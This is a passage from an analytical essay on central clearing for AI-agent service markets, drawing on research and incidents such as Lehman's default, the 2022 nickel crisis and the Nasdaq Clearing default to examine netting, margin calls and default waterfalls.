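It is unrealistic to assume that everybody deals with everybody. Real financial networks have a few dealers with many partners and a long tail of firms with only a handful. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, therefore replaced the fixed N − 1 partners with a number S that varies between participants. Average exposure is then proportional to E[S] × √K without a hub, where E[S] is the average number of partners. With one class cleared it is proportional to E[S] × √(K − 1) + E[√S], where E[√S] is the average of the square root of that number. The hub lowers average exposure if

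√K + √(K − 1) < E[S]/E[√S]

If everyone has N − 1 partners, the right-hand side is √(N − 1), as before.

Garratt and Zimmerman applied this to scale-free networks, in which newcomers tend to connect to participants who already have many partners. In their version, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the parties at both ends. As this network grows, the average number of partners stays close to four, and the right-hand side approaches 2.17. With two classes, the left-hand side is already 2.41, so a hub for one class among several always raises average exposure in such a network, whatever its size.

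Garratt and Zimmerman blame the network's dependence on a few key participants, but under their formula the cause is the small number of partners per participant. For a given average number of partners, an unequal distribution lowers E[√S] and so makes the condition easier to meet. If every participant had exactly four partners, the right-hand side would be 2.00 instead of 2.17 and the critical number of classes would be 1.56 instead of 1.73, which makes the condition harder to meet.

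Their other model supports this reading. About a tenth of its participants form a tightly connected core, and each of the rest has a 10% chance of a link to any given core member. A hub for one of two classes starts to lower average exposure once the network has more than 93 participants, even though they average fewer than three partners each.

The hub's effect also varies by participant, which the averages don't show. With two classes, the hub lowers an operator's exposure if it has at least six partners and raises it if it has fewer. With four classes, the threshold is 14. A typical operator whose agents buy from three or four suppliers would therefore be more exposed with the hub, while the large platforms would be less exposed.

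Garratt and Zimmerman do find that clearing reduces the variance of exposures in large scale-free networks, and they suggest that this could justify a hub for participants who dislike risk. But for a participant with a known number of partners, the variance in their model is the same with and without the hub. All of the reduction comes from narrowing the gap between participants with many partners and those with few. An operator that knows it has few partners therefore gets no reduction in variance, though a regulator who worries about the largest exposures might still value the narrower gap.

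### When one service is riskier than the rest

Another assumption in the basic model is that all classes are equally risky. Duffie and Zhu relaxed it with a ratio, R, which compares the expected exposure in the class to be cleared with the expected exposure in all other classes combined, for a given pair of dealers. Clearing the class lowers total exposure if

R > 2√(N − 1)/(N − 2)

Eight dealers were then preparing to clear credit default swaps through a new hub. With eight dealers, R has to exceed 88% for a hub to lower exposure, and with 26 it has to exceed 41.7%. Duffie and Zhu estimated R at about 32% from June 2008 market data, so a hub for credit default swaps alone looked like a mistake. A hub for interest rate swaps, a much larger market, looked worthwhile.

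Cont and Kokholm (2012), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, replied that this conclusion depends on treating a dollar of credit default swaps as no riskier than a dollar of anything else. On that assumption, with 2010 figures, a hub for credit default swaps would need 461 members to lower exposure, more than any clearinghouse could realistically have. If the swaps are three times as risky per dollar, it needs 54. If exposures in different classes also have a correlation of 10%, so that a dealer who is owed money in one class is slightly more likely to be owed money in another, it needs only 17. Correlation helps the hub because debts that run in the same direction don't offset each other, so two dealers lose less netting when they move their swaps to the hub.

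Cont and Kokholm also simulated a market of 20 dealers, using the contract volumes of the ten largest American dealers and giving ten European dealers the same volumes. The percentages below compare total expected exposure with that of the same market without clearing, assuming exposures are independent and normally distributed.

| What is cleared | Expected exposure compared with no clearing |
|---|---|
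| Interest rate swaps only | 74% |
| Credit default swaps only | 102% |
| Both, through two hubs | 64% |
| Both, through one hub | 56% |

These results contradict Duffie and Zhu less than the fall from 461 members to 17 suggests. Adding a hub for credit default swaps still reduced exposure only when interest rate swaps had already moved to a hub, even with the risk per dollar of credit default swaps set at two and a half times that of interest rate swaps. One joint hub again reduced exposure the most, though Cont and Kokholm add that it would concentrate systemic risk and be harder to run. The smallest dealers gained almost nothing, and State Street's exposure rose by 1% in both two-class arrangements.

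The example with 12 operators is just as sensitive. If one service is about 15% riskier than each of the other three, clearing it alone leaves exposure unchanged. If all four are equally risky but have a correlation of 10%, clearing one lowers exposure from 10.01 to 9.65. If the correlation is minus 10%, clearing one raises exposure from 7.34 to 8.12. A negative correlation would arise where two firms trade in both directions, for instance if one supplies data in return for code. The number of services therefore isn't enough to determine whether clearing one lowers exposure. A planner would also need to know which services create the largest debts and whether the same pairs of firms buy from each other.

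### When the largest participants clear less

In all of these models, a class is cleared either for everyone or for no one. In practice participants have some choice, and a hub can then raise exposure even within a single class. *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing* (D'Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a simple case. A owes D $3 and D owes A $2, so D's net exposure to A is $1. If only the $2 debt moves to the hub, D's exposure to A rises to $3.

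Uneven clearing can also make a circle of debts more dangerous. In another of their examples, three banks each owe the next bank 3 and the previous bank 1, which leaves a net debt of 2 running round the circle. Each bank also owes 3 to outside creditors. If every bank expects the others not to pay, each needs assets worth 3 + 2 = 5 to survive. With less, their expectation comes true, because each bank fails when its neighbour does. If a hub clears the large debts, only the small ones remain and assets of 4 are enough. If it clears the small debts, nothing offsets the large ones and each bank needs 6.

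D'Erasmo and colleagues then looked for uneven clearing in supervisory reports from American banks. For the six largest, which they call the core, the cleared share of derivatives was about 33% in 2015 and 36.6% at the end of 2021. For the other banks in the reports, the periphery, it rose from 19% in 2015 to 28% at the end of 2022. They read this as a sign that regulation pushed the periphery to clear through hubs while the core largely kept its existing practices, a pattern that could make a failure in the core spread further.

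The evidence for that reading is indirect. The core still clears a larger share of its business than the periphery does, and we can't tell from the published shares whether the debts a given pair owe each other end up in different places. The supervisory data do show that circles of debt inside the core persisted after the reforms, when the hubs were already running.

A clearing layer for agents could easily raise exposure if it handles only one side of a trading relationship. A large platform that trades with thousands of small operators already nets well on its own books and may prefer to keep its dealings private. If the operators clear what they owe the platform through the hub, but the platform keeps what it owes them outside it, each operator can no longer offset the two amounts. The hub's total volume would still look healthy. Requiring both directions of a relationship to be cleared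 together, or neither, would prevent this.

### What agents could offset

Every model so far treats a debt as a sum of money. This works for derivatives because a dealer can replace a lost contract at a market price. Much of what agents promise each other can't be treated as a sum of money. Suppose firm A's agent owes firm B a legal draft, and firm B's agent owes firm A a booked venue, each worth about $500. Cancelling the two promises would leave B without a draft and A without a venue.

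The fees for the draft and the venue do cancel. So do refunds, penalties and forfeited deposits, if they are in the same currency and due at the same time. Some services are also uniform enough to cancel, such as an hour on a given type of server or a thousand calls to a given AI model. But a hub can safely net a fee only after confirming that it is due. In the bug-fix example, the fee due was $1,300, not the agreed $1,500, and it stayed provisional for 24 hours. A hub that nets before then may have to recalculate everyone's position if an appeal succeeds.

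Unfinished work also creates exposure, and this is harder to measure. If a coding agent's operator goes bankrupt halfway through a job, the client loses whatever it costs to have someone else finish, minus any fee it hasn't yet paid. There is no published price for finishing the job, so a hub would have to estimate the loss to include it in its netting. A wrong estimate would shift money between firms that had nothing to do with the job.

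Even pure money debts offset each other only if they run in different directions. In Duffie and Zhu's model, participants are as likely to be creditors as debtors, which fits derivatives dealers well. Agent markets may be more like shops and shoppers, where some agents mostly sell and others mostly buy. If 100 buyers each owe a data provider $10, the provider has an exposure of $1,000. If the debts go through a hub, the hub owes the provider the same $1,000, so netting hasn't reduced the exposure, and the provider now depends on one debtor instead of 100. That could still be worthwhile if the hub is much more reliable than the buyers, but then the benefit comes from the hub's guarantee rather than from netting.

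Ling and colleagues found that, in the payments traced so far, two wallets almost never pay each other in both directions. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 432,913 x402 settlements on Base, worth only $130,171 in total. Most of that value moved on a single day, in transfers that cycled back to where they started. A hub would cancel those circular transfers completely, but they posed no credit risk.

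### Batched payments

Several payment systems for agents now combine many small payments, mainly to save fees, and their descriptions often mention netting or clearing. *Batched settlement*, by Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, describes one such system. A buyer deposits money, then signs an authorisation for each purchase. Circle's system checks the signature, locks the purchase amount in the buyer's deposit and lets the seller deliver at once. Later it works out the net change in every participant's balance and records all the changes in a single blockchain transaction. According to Circle, a batch contains thousands of transactions, and batching lowers the smallest worthwhile payment from roughly $0.01 to $0.000001.

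Because buyers deposit the money first, the seller doesn't risk a buyer being unable to pay. Between delivery and settlement, the seller depends on the batching system. Multilateral netting here reduces the number of blockchain entries but barely changes credit exposure, which was already close to zero.

*Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) presents a more ambitious design with the same basic structure. The goal is to handle hundreds of millions of payments per second, partly because the internet company Cloudflare alone serves more than 81 million web requests per second, and site owners may start to charge agents for them. The expected users are millions of agents paying a few thousand service providers around $0.001 at a time, so almost all the debts would run from agents to providers.

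In Bajillion, an operator (here the company that runs the payment service) countersigns each payment as a promise to the seller. At the end of a period called an epoch, it posts only the resulting balances. A buyer can never lose more than it signed for, but a dishonest operator can leave out payments it promised to sellers. If a seller proves the omission, the system halts and everyone withdraws their last settled balance, but the seller still doesn't receive the omitted payments. O'Grady and Policharla let each seller decide how much to deliver before the epoch closes. A seller that serves 1,000 requests per second at $0.001 each would have $300 at risk after five minutes.

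These systems rely little on netting. In Bajillion, for example, an agent that starts an epoch with $1 and earns $5 during it can by default spend only $1 until the epoch closes. This rule lets the operator process each buyer's payments independently and therefore faster, but agents have to deposit more money than if they could spend their earnings immediately. Reducing such deposits is one of the main attractions of netting in finance. O'Grady and Policharla mention that an operator could relax the rule.

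x402 has also added batches. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, describe agents that hand over signed vouchers, which sellers redeem in bulk, so that thousands of small purchases cost about as much to settle as one. This bundles payments without offsetting anything.

On longer jobs, prepayment shifts the exposure from the seller to the client. A client that pays $1,500 in advance for a week of software work loses its money if the seller fails on Wednesday. Escrow protects both sides, but it ties up the $1,500 for the week. Firms that hire many agents at once would have strong reasons to ask for credit instead, as they do with human contractors.

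Credit is already available for small purchases. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* describes a "deferred" scheme in which an agent proves who will pay and gets the content immediately, while the seller collects daily, in batches or by subscription. Payment can go through ordinary bank and card systems as well as stablecoins. Until the seller collects, it risks not being paid, but for a site that sells 50,000 pages a day at $0.001 each, this exposure grows by only $50 a day.

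### Netting without a hub

Even where agents run up debts, operators can do much of the netting without a central counterparty. The simplest way is for two operators to net all dealings between their agents under one agreement. If their agents have 25 independent debts of similar size, running in both directions, netting them together cuts the expected exposure to a fifth of what it would be without netting. This requires only a reliable record of which agent belongs to which operator.

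Compression goes further and removes circles of contracts. Participants submit their contracts to a service, which finds a smaller set that leaves everyone with the same net position, and they replace the old contracts with the new ones. The service never becomes a party to the contracts. Dealers used compression heavily in 2008 and 2009, and by early 2009 the market for credit default swaps had shrunk to roughly half its mid-2008 size by face value. Duffie and Zhu noted that this had greatly reduced the benefit a hub could still add. Compression continued after central clearing began. Between March 2009 and December 2010, the face value of the ten largest American dealers' credit derivatives fell from $30.3 trillion to $22.1 trillion, which Cont and Kokholm attribute to both compression and central clearing.

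The three firms could do this on Thursday morning. A owes B $100, B owes C $80 and C owes A $70, so $70 can come off every debt. A then owes B $30, B owes C $10 and C owes nothing. Total payments fall from $250 to $40, close to the hub's $30, and no firm has to deal with a new partner. If A agrees to pay C directly, it can pay B $20 and C $10, which brings the total to $30, the same as the hub's.

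Compression needs the consent of every firm whose contracts change, and someone who can see all the debts. A hub that only keeps records could fill that role, and software agents could probably consent much faster than banks' back offices do. Compression also avoids the problem with a hub that handles only one service, because the remaining debts stay with the original partners, where they can still offset debts from other services.

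Compression doesn't guarantee that the debts it leaves will be paid. If A collapses on Thursday afternoon, its remaining $30 debt is a loss to B, or to B and C. A central counterparty would pay them, but it would ask A for collateral before taking on that risk, and for more whenever A looked weaker.

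## How collateral demands can drain participants in a crisis

A central counterparty can guarantee payment because it takes collateral first. In the three-firm example, $25 of collateral from A covered most of what A failed to pay. But a central counterparty requires more collateral when prices become less stable, usually from many participants on the same day. A participant that can't raise the money in time defaults, even if it owns far more than it owes.

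### Two margin calls on one contract

Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. When a contract's price moves, the hub collects cash from the side that lost and passes it to the side that gained, at least once a day. Initial margin covers losses that could occur after a participant defaults and before the hub has replaced or sold that participant's contracts. The hub holds this collateral while the contract is open, and usually accepts safe bonds as well as cash.

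Suppose an operator has promised to deliver 100,000 hours of server time in three months at $2.00 an hour, and a hub guarantees the deal. If the contract price rises to $2.20 in a day, the operator has lost $20,000 and owes that amount in variation margin.

For initial margin, the hub has to estimate how far the price could move next. A simple model is

initial margin = 2.75 × σ × √h × V

Here V is the contract's value, σ is the standard deviation of daily price changes, and h is the number of days the hub needs to close the position. If price changes follow a bell curve, 2.75 standard deviations cover 99.7% of outcomes, the level the finance scholar Pirrong uses as an example in *A Bill of Goods*. With σ at 2% and h at two days, the seller posts about $15,560 on its $200,000 contract.

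The model then updates σ from recent prices. A common method gives most of the weight to the old estimate and a little to the latest price change, r:

new σ² = 0.94 × old σ² + 0.06 × r²

The 10% jump raises σ from 2% to 3.12%. With the contract now worth $220,000, initial margin rises to about $26,730, so the seller owes another $11,170. Its two margin calls total $31,170, about twice the collateral it had posted that morning.

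The seller may be no poorer if it owns the servers, because its server time has risen in value, but it can't pay a margin call with next quarter's server time. The buyer receives the $20,000, but the model also raises the buyer's initial margin by $11,170, because higher volatility means either side could lose more. Variation margin only moves cash between participants, while the rise in initial margin takes a total of $22,340 from them.

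### Credit risk becomes liquidity risk

Without collateral, the buyer in this example would have been owed $20,000 until the contract ended, in effect lending the seller the money. Clearing removes that loan, so the buyer no longer has to worry that the seller will fail in month three, but the seller has to find cash within hours. Pirrong argues that this is a poor bargain in a crisis, when lenders are pulling back. If the seller borrows from a bank to pay the hub, the bank's loan replaces the buyer's and may be more fragile. Some firms, for instance, raise cash through short-term loans backed by weak securities, and lenders in that market sharply tightened their terms in 2008.

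Higher initial margin can also lead to further increases. It makes positions more expensive to hold, so some participants sell, and their sales move the price further. The model's volatility estimate then rises, which raises margin again. Regulators call such demands procyclical, meaning that they rise with market stress and can make it worse. Raising margin still makes sense for the hub, which answers to its members and doesn't bear the harm caused elsewhere. Pirrong compares the hub to a town that raises its levee and sends the floodwater to its neighbours.

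Pirrong argues that variation margin can drain the system even though every dollar paid reaches another participant, because the winners don't readily lend the money back to the losers. The crash of October 1987 supports this. On Black Monday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) made $2 billion of margin calls during the day, compared with about $120 million on a typical day. One firm that owed $207 million missed the 7 a.m. deadline, and its bank refused an overdraft until CME executives appealed to the firm's chairman in person. The CME was then late with some of its own payments, and rumours that its clearinghouse would fail added to the selling. Public assurances from the Federal Reserve and extensive bank lending got the market through.

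Pirrong concedes that collateral demands can also drain participants in pairwise markets. The argument shows that clearing changes the form of the risk, but not whether the new form is worse. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its collateral covered the losses at both the CME and the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet, so other members lost nothing there.

### March 2020

The best figures on a system-wide collateral squeeze come from a joint review of the pandemic turmoil by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), the payments committee of the Bank for International Settlements (CPMI) and the international body of securities regulators (IOSCO). Variation margin calls by central counterparties peaked at $140 billion on 9 March 2020, and initial margin for cleared trades rose by roughly $300 billion over the month (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2022).

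The follow-up report, BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), puts the rise in initial margin at 40% between the end of February and mid-March, which implies a starting level of about $750 billion. The rise was 62% for exchange-traded derivatives and more than 300% for shares, but only about 20% for interest rate swaps and foreign exchange. Differences in volatility explain much of this spread, but the increases also depended on the margin models, including how conservative their margins had been in calm times.

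These figures overstate how much the models contributed to the squeeze, because heavier trading also raised margin. Participants did pay, and markets generally held up, with no widespread worry that counterparties would fail. March 2020 is therefore good evidence that a hub's demands can jump for everyone at once, but much weaker evidence that the jump can cause participants to fail.

### Nickel in March 2022

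The London Metal Exchange (LME) came much closer to breaking. After Russia, a major nickel producer, invaded Ukraine, traders feared a nickel shortage. Tsingshan, a large maker of nickel and stainless steel, had sold between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes short, so it lost money as the price rose. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) reports that about a fifth of this position was on the exchange and the rest was in pairwise contracts with banks.

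The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million. According to its *Final Notice* (2025), margin calls reached a record $3.5 billion on Friday 4 March, and the call on Monday morning was $5.1 billion. Several members paid late, and one still hadn't paid by the end of the day. Nickel closed on Monday at $50,300 a tonne, up more than 65% from that morning's open. Early on Tuesday it reached $101,365.

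Margin calls helped push up the price of nickel. Some short sellers bought nickel to avoid further calls, and some clearing members bought it because clients had failed to pay margin on pairwise contracts. Home (2023), a commodities columnist, reports that the independent review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that two buyers trying to cut their risk kept bidding as the price rose towards its peak. The price stopped rising only when both backed off at the same time.

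LME Clear, the exchange's clearinghouse, was due to call another $19.75 billion in margin on Tuesday, payable by 9 a.m. The exchange estimated that this would put seven of its 45 clearing members into default, and that calls to cover the resulting losses and refill the default fund would put five more at risk. Instead, LME Clear froze margins at Monday's closing price, and the exchange stopped trading and cancelled eight hours of trades, wiping out about $1.3 billion of gains and losses.

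The estimate of twelve defaults comes from the exchange's own court filings, in a case where it had to justify the cancellation. Heilbron separately analyzed public data and also found signs of severe stress. In that quarter, one account's variation margin call exceeded its initial margin by $2 billion. The spiral had other causes besides margin. At 4:49 a.m. on Tuesday, junior staff in Hong Kong had switched off the automatic limits on price moves, and nickel rose from $60,000 to its peak in 79 minutes. The FCA found that the largest cause was the interaction between the exchange and large bilateral positions, which the exchange couldn't see.

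### Would pairwise dealing have been gentler?

A market without a hub would still have margin calls, because pairwise dealers demand collateral too. Heilbron estimates that Tsingshan faced variation margin calls of about $1.1 billion on its cleared nickel contracts and about $4.4 billion on its pairwise ones. In March 2020, variation margin calls were large in both cleared and pairwise markets. Regulators have phased in collateral rules for uncleared derivatives since 2013, and A&O Shearman's *BCBS and IOSCO Joint Report On Implementation Of Margin Requirements* dates the last phase to September 2022.

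The defence is weaker for initial margin, which jumped at the hubs in March 2020 but stayed fairly stable on uncleared derivatives. Pairwise creditors can also be patient. A week after the nickel spike, Tsingshan announced a standstill in which its brokers would neither call for margin nor close its positions while it arranged funding. A hub that gave one member such leeway would be risking the other members' money. But a pairwise creditor can also refuse to deal any more, and no rulebook limits how suddenly it does so.

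A hub's rules are public in advance, but this helps participants less than it should. About 76% of the central counterparties in the standard setters' survey offered members a tool for simulating margin, yet only 46% of the intermediaries surveyed could estimate a margin call before it came. In London, the rulebook allowed the exchange to cancel trades where it "considers it appropriate". The High Court upheld the cancellation, but hardly anyone could have planned for the exchange to use the rule on that scale.

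### More warning, but few hard limits

After the nickel crisis, the LME introduced daily price limits and weekly reports of pairwise positions. The global response has mostly concerned information. Under BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's ten proposals of January 2025, hubs would let members simulate their margin under past crises, publish a standard measure of how sharply margin reacts to stress, and explain when staff may override a model. Clearing members would tell hubs about their exposures and cash needs across all the hubs they use.

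In May, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed adding the eight proposals aimed at hubs to existing guidance without creating new standards. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, welcomed the work but complained that margin rises had been sharp and hard to predict. CCP Global (2026), which represents the hubs, replied that disclosure by clearing members was even more urgent. Both complaints have merit because a hub knows its own margin formula but not what its members owe elsewhere, as the nickel case showed.

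In December 2024, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, issued recommendations on how well investment funds, insurers and other non-banks prepare for margin calls. The Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Liquidity preparedness for margin and collateral calls* (FSI, 2026), lists the weaknesses that prompted them, including poor stress testing and collateral management. In the UK, final rules for clearinghouses are due in 2027, with a deadline of April 2028, according to *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026).

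Margin calls have kept growing. *NSCC issues record $27.6bn margin call in Q2* (Walker, 2026) reports a new high at the main American clearinghouse for shares. Newer margin models remove some sudden jumps, but *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (Clancy, 2026) reports complaints from banks that these models are less predictable and sometimes require too little collateral.

### What steadier margins cost

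A hub can also limit the jump in collateral. The table roughly compares three remedies, using the server contract as the example. A floor stops the model from assuming volatility below a set level, here 4%. A buffer adds 25% to the requirement in calm times, which participants can use up when the requirement rises. Advance notice delays the call by a day without changing the amount. The last column assumes that collateral costs the seller 5% a year.

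| Rule | Initial margin before the jump | Extra initial margin called | Added cost of a calm year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $15,560 | $11,170 | none |
| 25% buffer | $19,450 | $7,280 | $190 |
| Floor at 4% volatility | $31,110 | $3,110 | $780 |
| One day's notice | $15,560 | $11,170, a day later | none |

The floor does the most to smooth the collateral call, but it doubles the collateral required in ordinary times. If clearing is voluntary, that could push participants to deal outside the hub, where they might also lose the benefit of netting. The buffer is cheaper, but it would be empty if a second jump followed. Giving the seller notice costs the seller nothing, but it leaves the hub $11,170 short if the seller fails that day, and other members may have to cover the gap.

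None of the three reduces the $20,000 of variation margin, which was the larger call in the example. Losses from price changes also made up almost all of the $19.75 billion that LME Clear never called, so floors and buffers would have done little for nickel traders that Tuesday. Participants can prepare for variation margin only by holding cash, arranging firm credit lines, or taking smaller positions.

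### When the hub asks agents for more

Most work that agents sell has no market price, so a hub would react to other signs of trouble, such as a surge in failed jobs. RAILS already links its exposure score to collateral, checks and payment delays. The score's inputs describe one job and one agent, but a hub that discovered a flaw in widely used software would have good reason to treat every job that uses the software as riskier.

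These demands add up across open jobs. Suppose an operator's agents finish 20 jobs a day on terms like those of Acme's bug fix: $1,500 per job, $500 of collateral, one day of work and a one-day hold on payment. The operator has 40 jobs open at any time, with $20,000 of collateral posted and $30,000 of fees on hold. If the hub raised collateral to the full $1,500 per job and held payment for three days, the operator would have 80 jobs open at the same pace, with $120,000 of collateral posted and $90,000 of fees on hold.

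The operator would have $210,000 tied up in the hub, up from $50,000. If it pays its own suppliers on delivery and its costs are close to its fees, it needs nearly all of that in cash. With only the original $50,000, it could finish fewer than five jobs a day. Its clients would wait, and so would the clients of every other operator under the same rule, although nobody had defaulted. More checks would add to the delay if they relied on human reviewers, who couldn't speed up to handle the extra work.

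Contracts for work have one advantage over derivatives. In RAILS, the parties agree on the collateral before a job starts, so a hub could apply tougher terms only to new jobs and let a week-long job finish on its old terms. This would give participants very little extra time if jobs lasted one day, because new contracts would replace all the old ones within days.

The spiral would also work through late deliveries rather than sales into a falling market. Operators short of cash might deliver late, and if the hub counted that as a violation, it would demand even more collateral for their next jobs. Pirrong describes the same loop where margin depends on credit ratings. A downgrade triggers a demand for collateral, which weakens the firm further, as happened to Enron and AIG. A hub could break this loop by not counting delays as violations when its own new demands had caused them.

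Agents could answer a margin call in seconds, at any hour, by moving money between accounts or drawing on a credit line. This would help an operator whose cash is in the wrong place, but not one waiting for a bank to decide whether to trust it, like the firm that missed its deadline in 1987. If people still approve new credit, the hub should base its deadline on how long they need. Shortening deadlines because agents can pay instantly would take away that time, along with the chance to question a mistaken call, such as one in 1987 that was more than double the correct amount.

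Speed helps operators leave at least as much as it helps them find cash. An operator that expects terms to tighten has a reason to withdraw spare collateral and refuse new work immediately, and a stronger one if it expects others to do the same. People need hours to reach that conclusion, while agents could act on it as soon as the hub announces the change, particularly if many of them run on the same model. Speed is therefore more likely to help when one operator is short of cash, and more likely to hurt when all of them are. Credit lines agreed in calm times, and increases phased in over several days, would give fast agents a better option than leaving.

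## Who pays when a participant fails

When a participant misses a margin call, the hub still owes money to everyone on the other side of that participant's contracts. It has to close out the failed positions, usually by selling them to other participants, and cover any loss from a fixed list of resources. The order of that list determines who pays, and therefore who has a reason to prevent the loss.

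### One loss, layer by layer

Suppose a hub has 11 participants. Each has paid $5 million into the default fund, and the hub has put up $5 million of its own capital. The rules also let the hub ask each surviving participant for up to $5 million more. One participant, which has posted $60 million of margin, then fails. The table shows how much of a $100 million loss and of a $200 million loss each layer of the default waterfall would cover.

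| Source, in order of use | Available | Used for a $100m loss | Used for a $200m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed participant's margin | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Failed participant's default fund share | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Hub's own capital | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| Other participants' default fund shares | $50m | $30m | $50m |
| Further calls on other participants | $50m | none | $50m |
| Loss left over | | none | $30m |

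With the smaller loss, each of the ten survivors loses $3 million and then has to refill its share of the fund. Each survivor's payment depends on its contribution to the fund, not on how much it dealt with the failed participant. Pirrong (2009), in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets*, compares this to a mutual insurance company. A member can lose money even if it has no net position at the hub, or if it made the same losing bet as the failed member.

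The larger loss also forces the hub to call for new money when participants may be short of cash. The last $30 million would have to come from elsewhere, such as a cut in what the hub pays participants whose contracts gained value. *To Share or Not to Share*, a Bank of Canada paper, uses a model to compare cash calls with cuts to gains. With cuts to gains, the degree of loss sharing changes how much participants trade. With cash calls, it doesn't change trading but affects the chance that participants pay when asked. The $50 million in the fifth row is therefore only promised, while the hub already holds the money in the rows above it. If participants don't pay what they promised, the hub itself could fail.

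Two standard rules determine how much a hub must hold in advance. "Cover one" requires enough to survive the failure of the participant that would cause the largest loss in extreme but plausible conditions. "Cover two" requires enough to survive the two largest such failures at once. Suppose that in a stress test, the three riskiest participants' losses exceed their margin by $40 million, $15 million and $12 million. The hub would then need $40 million under cover one and $55 million under cover two, which is the size of the fund in the example.

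Most major clearinghouses must meet the cover two rule, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), a conference report by the futures industry association FIA. The rule does not account for how likely a third failure is, which matters if many agents could fail together. It also assumes that somebody is left to take over the failed positions. John Davidson, then president of the Options Clearing Corporation, told the conference that cover two implies that the next several participants have the capacity to take them on.

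### Lehman's swaps

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it had 66,390 interest rate swap trades in five currencies at the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet, with a total face value of $9 trillion (LCH.Clearnet, *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved*, 2008). The amount at risk was far smaller, because face value is used only to calculate the interest payments and many of the swaps offset each other.

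The clearinghouse declared Lehman in default at 9:15 on Monday 15 September. By 9:40, six traders on loan from member banks had started to hedge the swaps, as de Terán (2008) reported in Financial News. To hedge a portfolio that loses money when interest rates rise, for example, traders add contracts that gain money when rates rise. This keeps losses from growing while the clearinghouse looks for buyers, but it doesn't recover earlier losses.

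On 23 September, LCH.Clearnet (2008) announced that its exposure had fallen by more than 90%. It then auctioned the hedged swaps, one currency at a time, between 24 September and 3 October. The whole operation used about a third of Lehman's margin, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

Much of this depended on preparation. Banks that joined the swap service had to promise to provide staff and take on the failed member's risk in a default, and they had rehearsed the process. Other parts of the default went less smoothly. Lehman had mixed some clients' futures positions with its own, and the clearinghouse couldn't get usable records from Lehman's offices, which delayed it by about 36 hours. Roger Liddell, the clearinghouse's chief executive, doubted that it would have had time to sort out the clients' positions without spare margin from other markets. Without that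 time, it would have had to close every position, leaving many clients without their hedges.

Lehman's positions were harder to unwind in Chicago, and its failure came closer to causing a loss than the London result suggests. In *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges*, Varma notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paid the winning dealer about 1.5 times the available collateral to take over Lehman's interest rate derivatives. Surplus collateral from Lehman's other positions prevented a possibly large loss. Varma asks whether the exchange had set margin too low, faced unusual volatility or sold in a panic.

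### One trader in Norway

Ten years later, a single trader caused far more damage at a smaller hub. Einar Aas, Norway's biggest taxpayer in 2016, was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018, the gap between them widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the hub's margin for this bet covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018).

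Aas couldn't meet the resulting margin call in full. Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning and invited four of its 166 members to bid in a closed auction. The auction resulted in a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' fund of €166 million covered the remaining €107 million. Members had until the following Monday to replace about 68% of their earlier contributions or face default themselves, as Gulf Times reported in *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power*, and all of them paid.

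Aas's portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in the commodity service but used up about two-thirds of the members' fund. BIS gives two reasons why his margin was low. The hub had halved the requirement on his German and Nordic positions because the two prices usually moved together, and his bet depended on the same pattern. It also charged nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held so much of a shrinking market that closing it out would be expensive. With hindsight, a rival clearinghouse executive told the FIA conference that her firm's extra charge for such a position would have covered the loss.

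It isn't clear how much of the loss came from the price move and how much from the sale. The move was 39% larger than the margin covered. If losses grew in proportion to the price gap, and that day's move caused the whole shortfall, Aas must have posted about €290 million in margin. BIS found no public record of the amount. If he posted less, part of the €114 million loss came from selling quickly to only four bidders.

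Nasdaq Clearing auctioned new contracts designed to gain when Aas's portfolio lost, rather than the portfolio itself, according to *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen. It then kept both the portfolio and the new contracts until June 2019. Nasdaq called this a perfect hedge. The supervisor replied that some of the new contracts had different underlying assets or terms from Aas's, so Nasdaq was still exposed to price changes, and found that it had held the positions for too long.

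Finansinspektionen also criticised Nasdaq Clearing's checks on its members. In November 2018, Nasdaq Clearing had told the supervisor about an error in its own margin calculation, and the supervisor found that the error had led it to call for too little margin. Finansinspektionen (2021) later stressed, in response to press reports, that it had not established a link between that error and the 2018 losses. The fine fell from SEK 300 million to SEK 250 million on appeal, and that ruling became final in 2023, according to the supervisor's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

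The members' final loss was much smaller than the €107 million they first had to pay. Aas agreed to liquidate his estate for his creditors, with recoveries going to the fund's contributors in proportion to their shares, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq Clearing also paid members about €20 million, and eventually put their losses at SEK 250–350 million (roughly €24–33 million). But members had needed to find the full €107 million within days, so the waterfall can strain participants' cash even when they get most of the money back.

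BIS attributes the difference from Lehman mainly to the portfolios. Lehman's swaps were fairly balanced and traded in an even larger market, so traders could hedge them on the first morning and auction them weeks later. Aas had one concentrated bet in a market with few possible buyers. According to Metro, he said that year that his position had been "too big in relation to the market's liquidity".

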